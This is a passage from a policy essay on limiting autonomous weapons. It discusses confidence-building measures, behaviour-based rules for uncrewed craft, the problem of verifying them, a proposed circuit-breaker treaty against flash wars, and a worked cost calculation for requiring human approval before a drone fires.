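Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They also suggested marking how autonomous a vehicle is and keeping autonomous weapons out of certain areas. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recommends crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents. Such measures are often voluntary, so a few governments can adopt them first and add detail later. A hotline suits encounters between ships better than exchanges between programs, which may be over before anyone can use it.

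An agreement could require uncrewed craft to keep a minimum distance, transmit a signed identity and avoid pointing targeting radars at each other. It could also require them to announce when they are out of contact with their operators. A commander who sees a drone approaching would then know whether calling its owner could still change its course.

### Can anyone check?

The most common objection to limits on autonomous weapons is that compliance is hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software within minutes. Shoker and colleagues note that states resist agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities, and are even less willing to limit themselves without a guarantee that rivals will do the same. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal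 autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not tell a reporter how its own review process applied to any particular weapon.

This objection is much stronger against a promise about software than against a rule about behaviour. If a drone comes within 500 metres of a ship or aims a targeting radar at it, the ship's sensors can record that without access to the drone's code. Rules of conduct should apply to all uncrewed craft, so that nobody has to prove which ones were autonomous. The records could still be disputed, especially if someone had spoofed a position.

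A more ambitious proposal needs much more trust. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* suggests a treaty that would build circuit breakers into every side's military AI. Software would track how fast a conflict was growing, using measures such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If growth passed an agreed level, the software would pause or scale back attacks on all sides but keep surveillance running so commanders could see what was happening.

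The proposal's comparison with chemical weapons inspections is not very reassuring, because chemical stocks are physical and software is easy to change. The two sides would also have to agree on the measurements during a battle. Even a perfect breaker would act only after the fighting had grown, so it would not protect the first misidentified aircraft. An aggressor might also seize what it wanted while staying just below the limit. To counter this, the proposal would include subtler forms of aggression in the measurements and let defenders respond in proportion, though it acknowledges that defenders may still suffer short-term defeats.

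### The price of waiting

The other main objection is that a side that asks before shooting may lose to one that doesn't. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, warns that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

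As with the sentry gun, the price of a pause depends on what the weapon is protecting. Suppose that asking before firing prevents 80 per cent of mistaken shots but lets an extra 30 per cent of real attackers hit first. Count the loss of a drone as 1 and the mistaken destruction of a friendly jet as 100. Asking is then better whenever

0.8 × 100 × (1 − p) > 0.3 × 1 × p

where p is the probability of an attack. A drone protecting only itself should therefore ask unless that probability is above 99.6 per cent. If the target is a warship whose loss counts as 1,000, the ship should ask only while the probability is below about 21 per cent.

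These figures support a limited rule like the one Leys proposed for drone swarms. The rule would not apply when people were in danger. An opponent could exploit it by shooting at the drones, knowing they would be slow to fire back, but would gain little beyond destroying some of them, and the surviving drones would have recorded who fired first.
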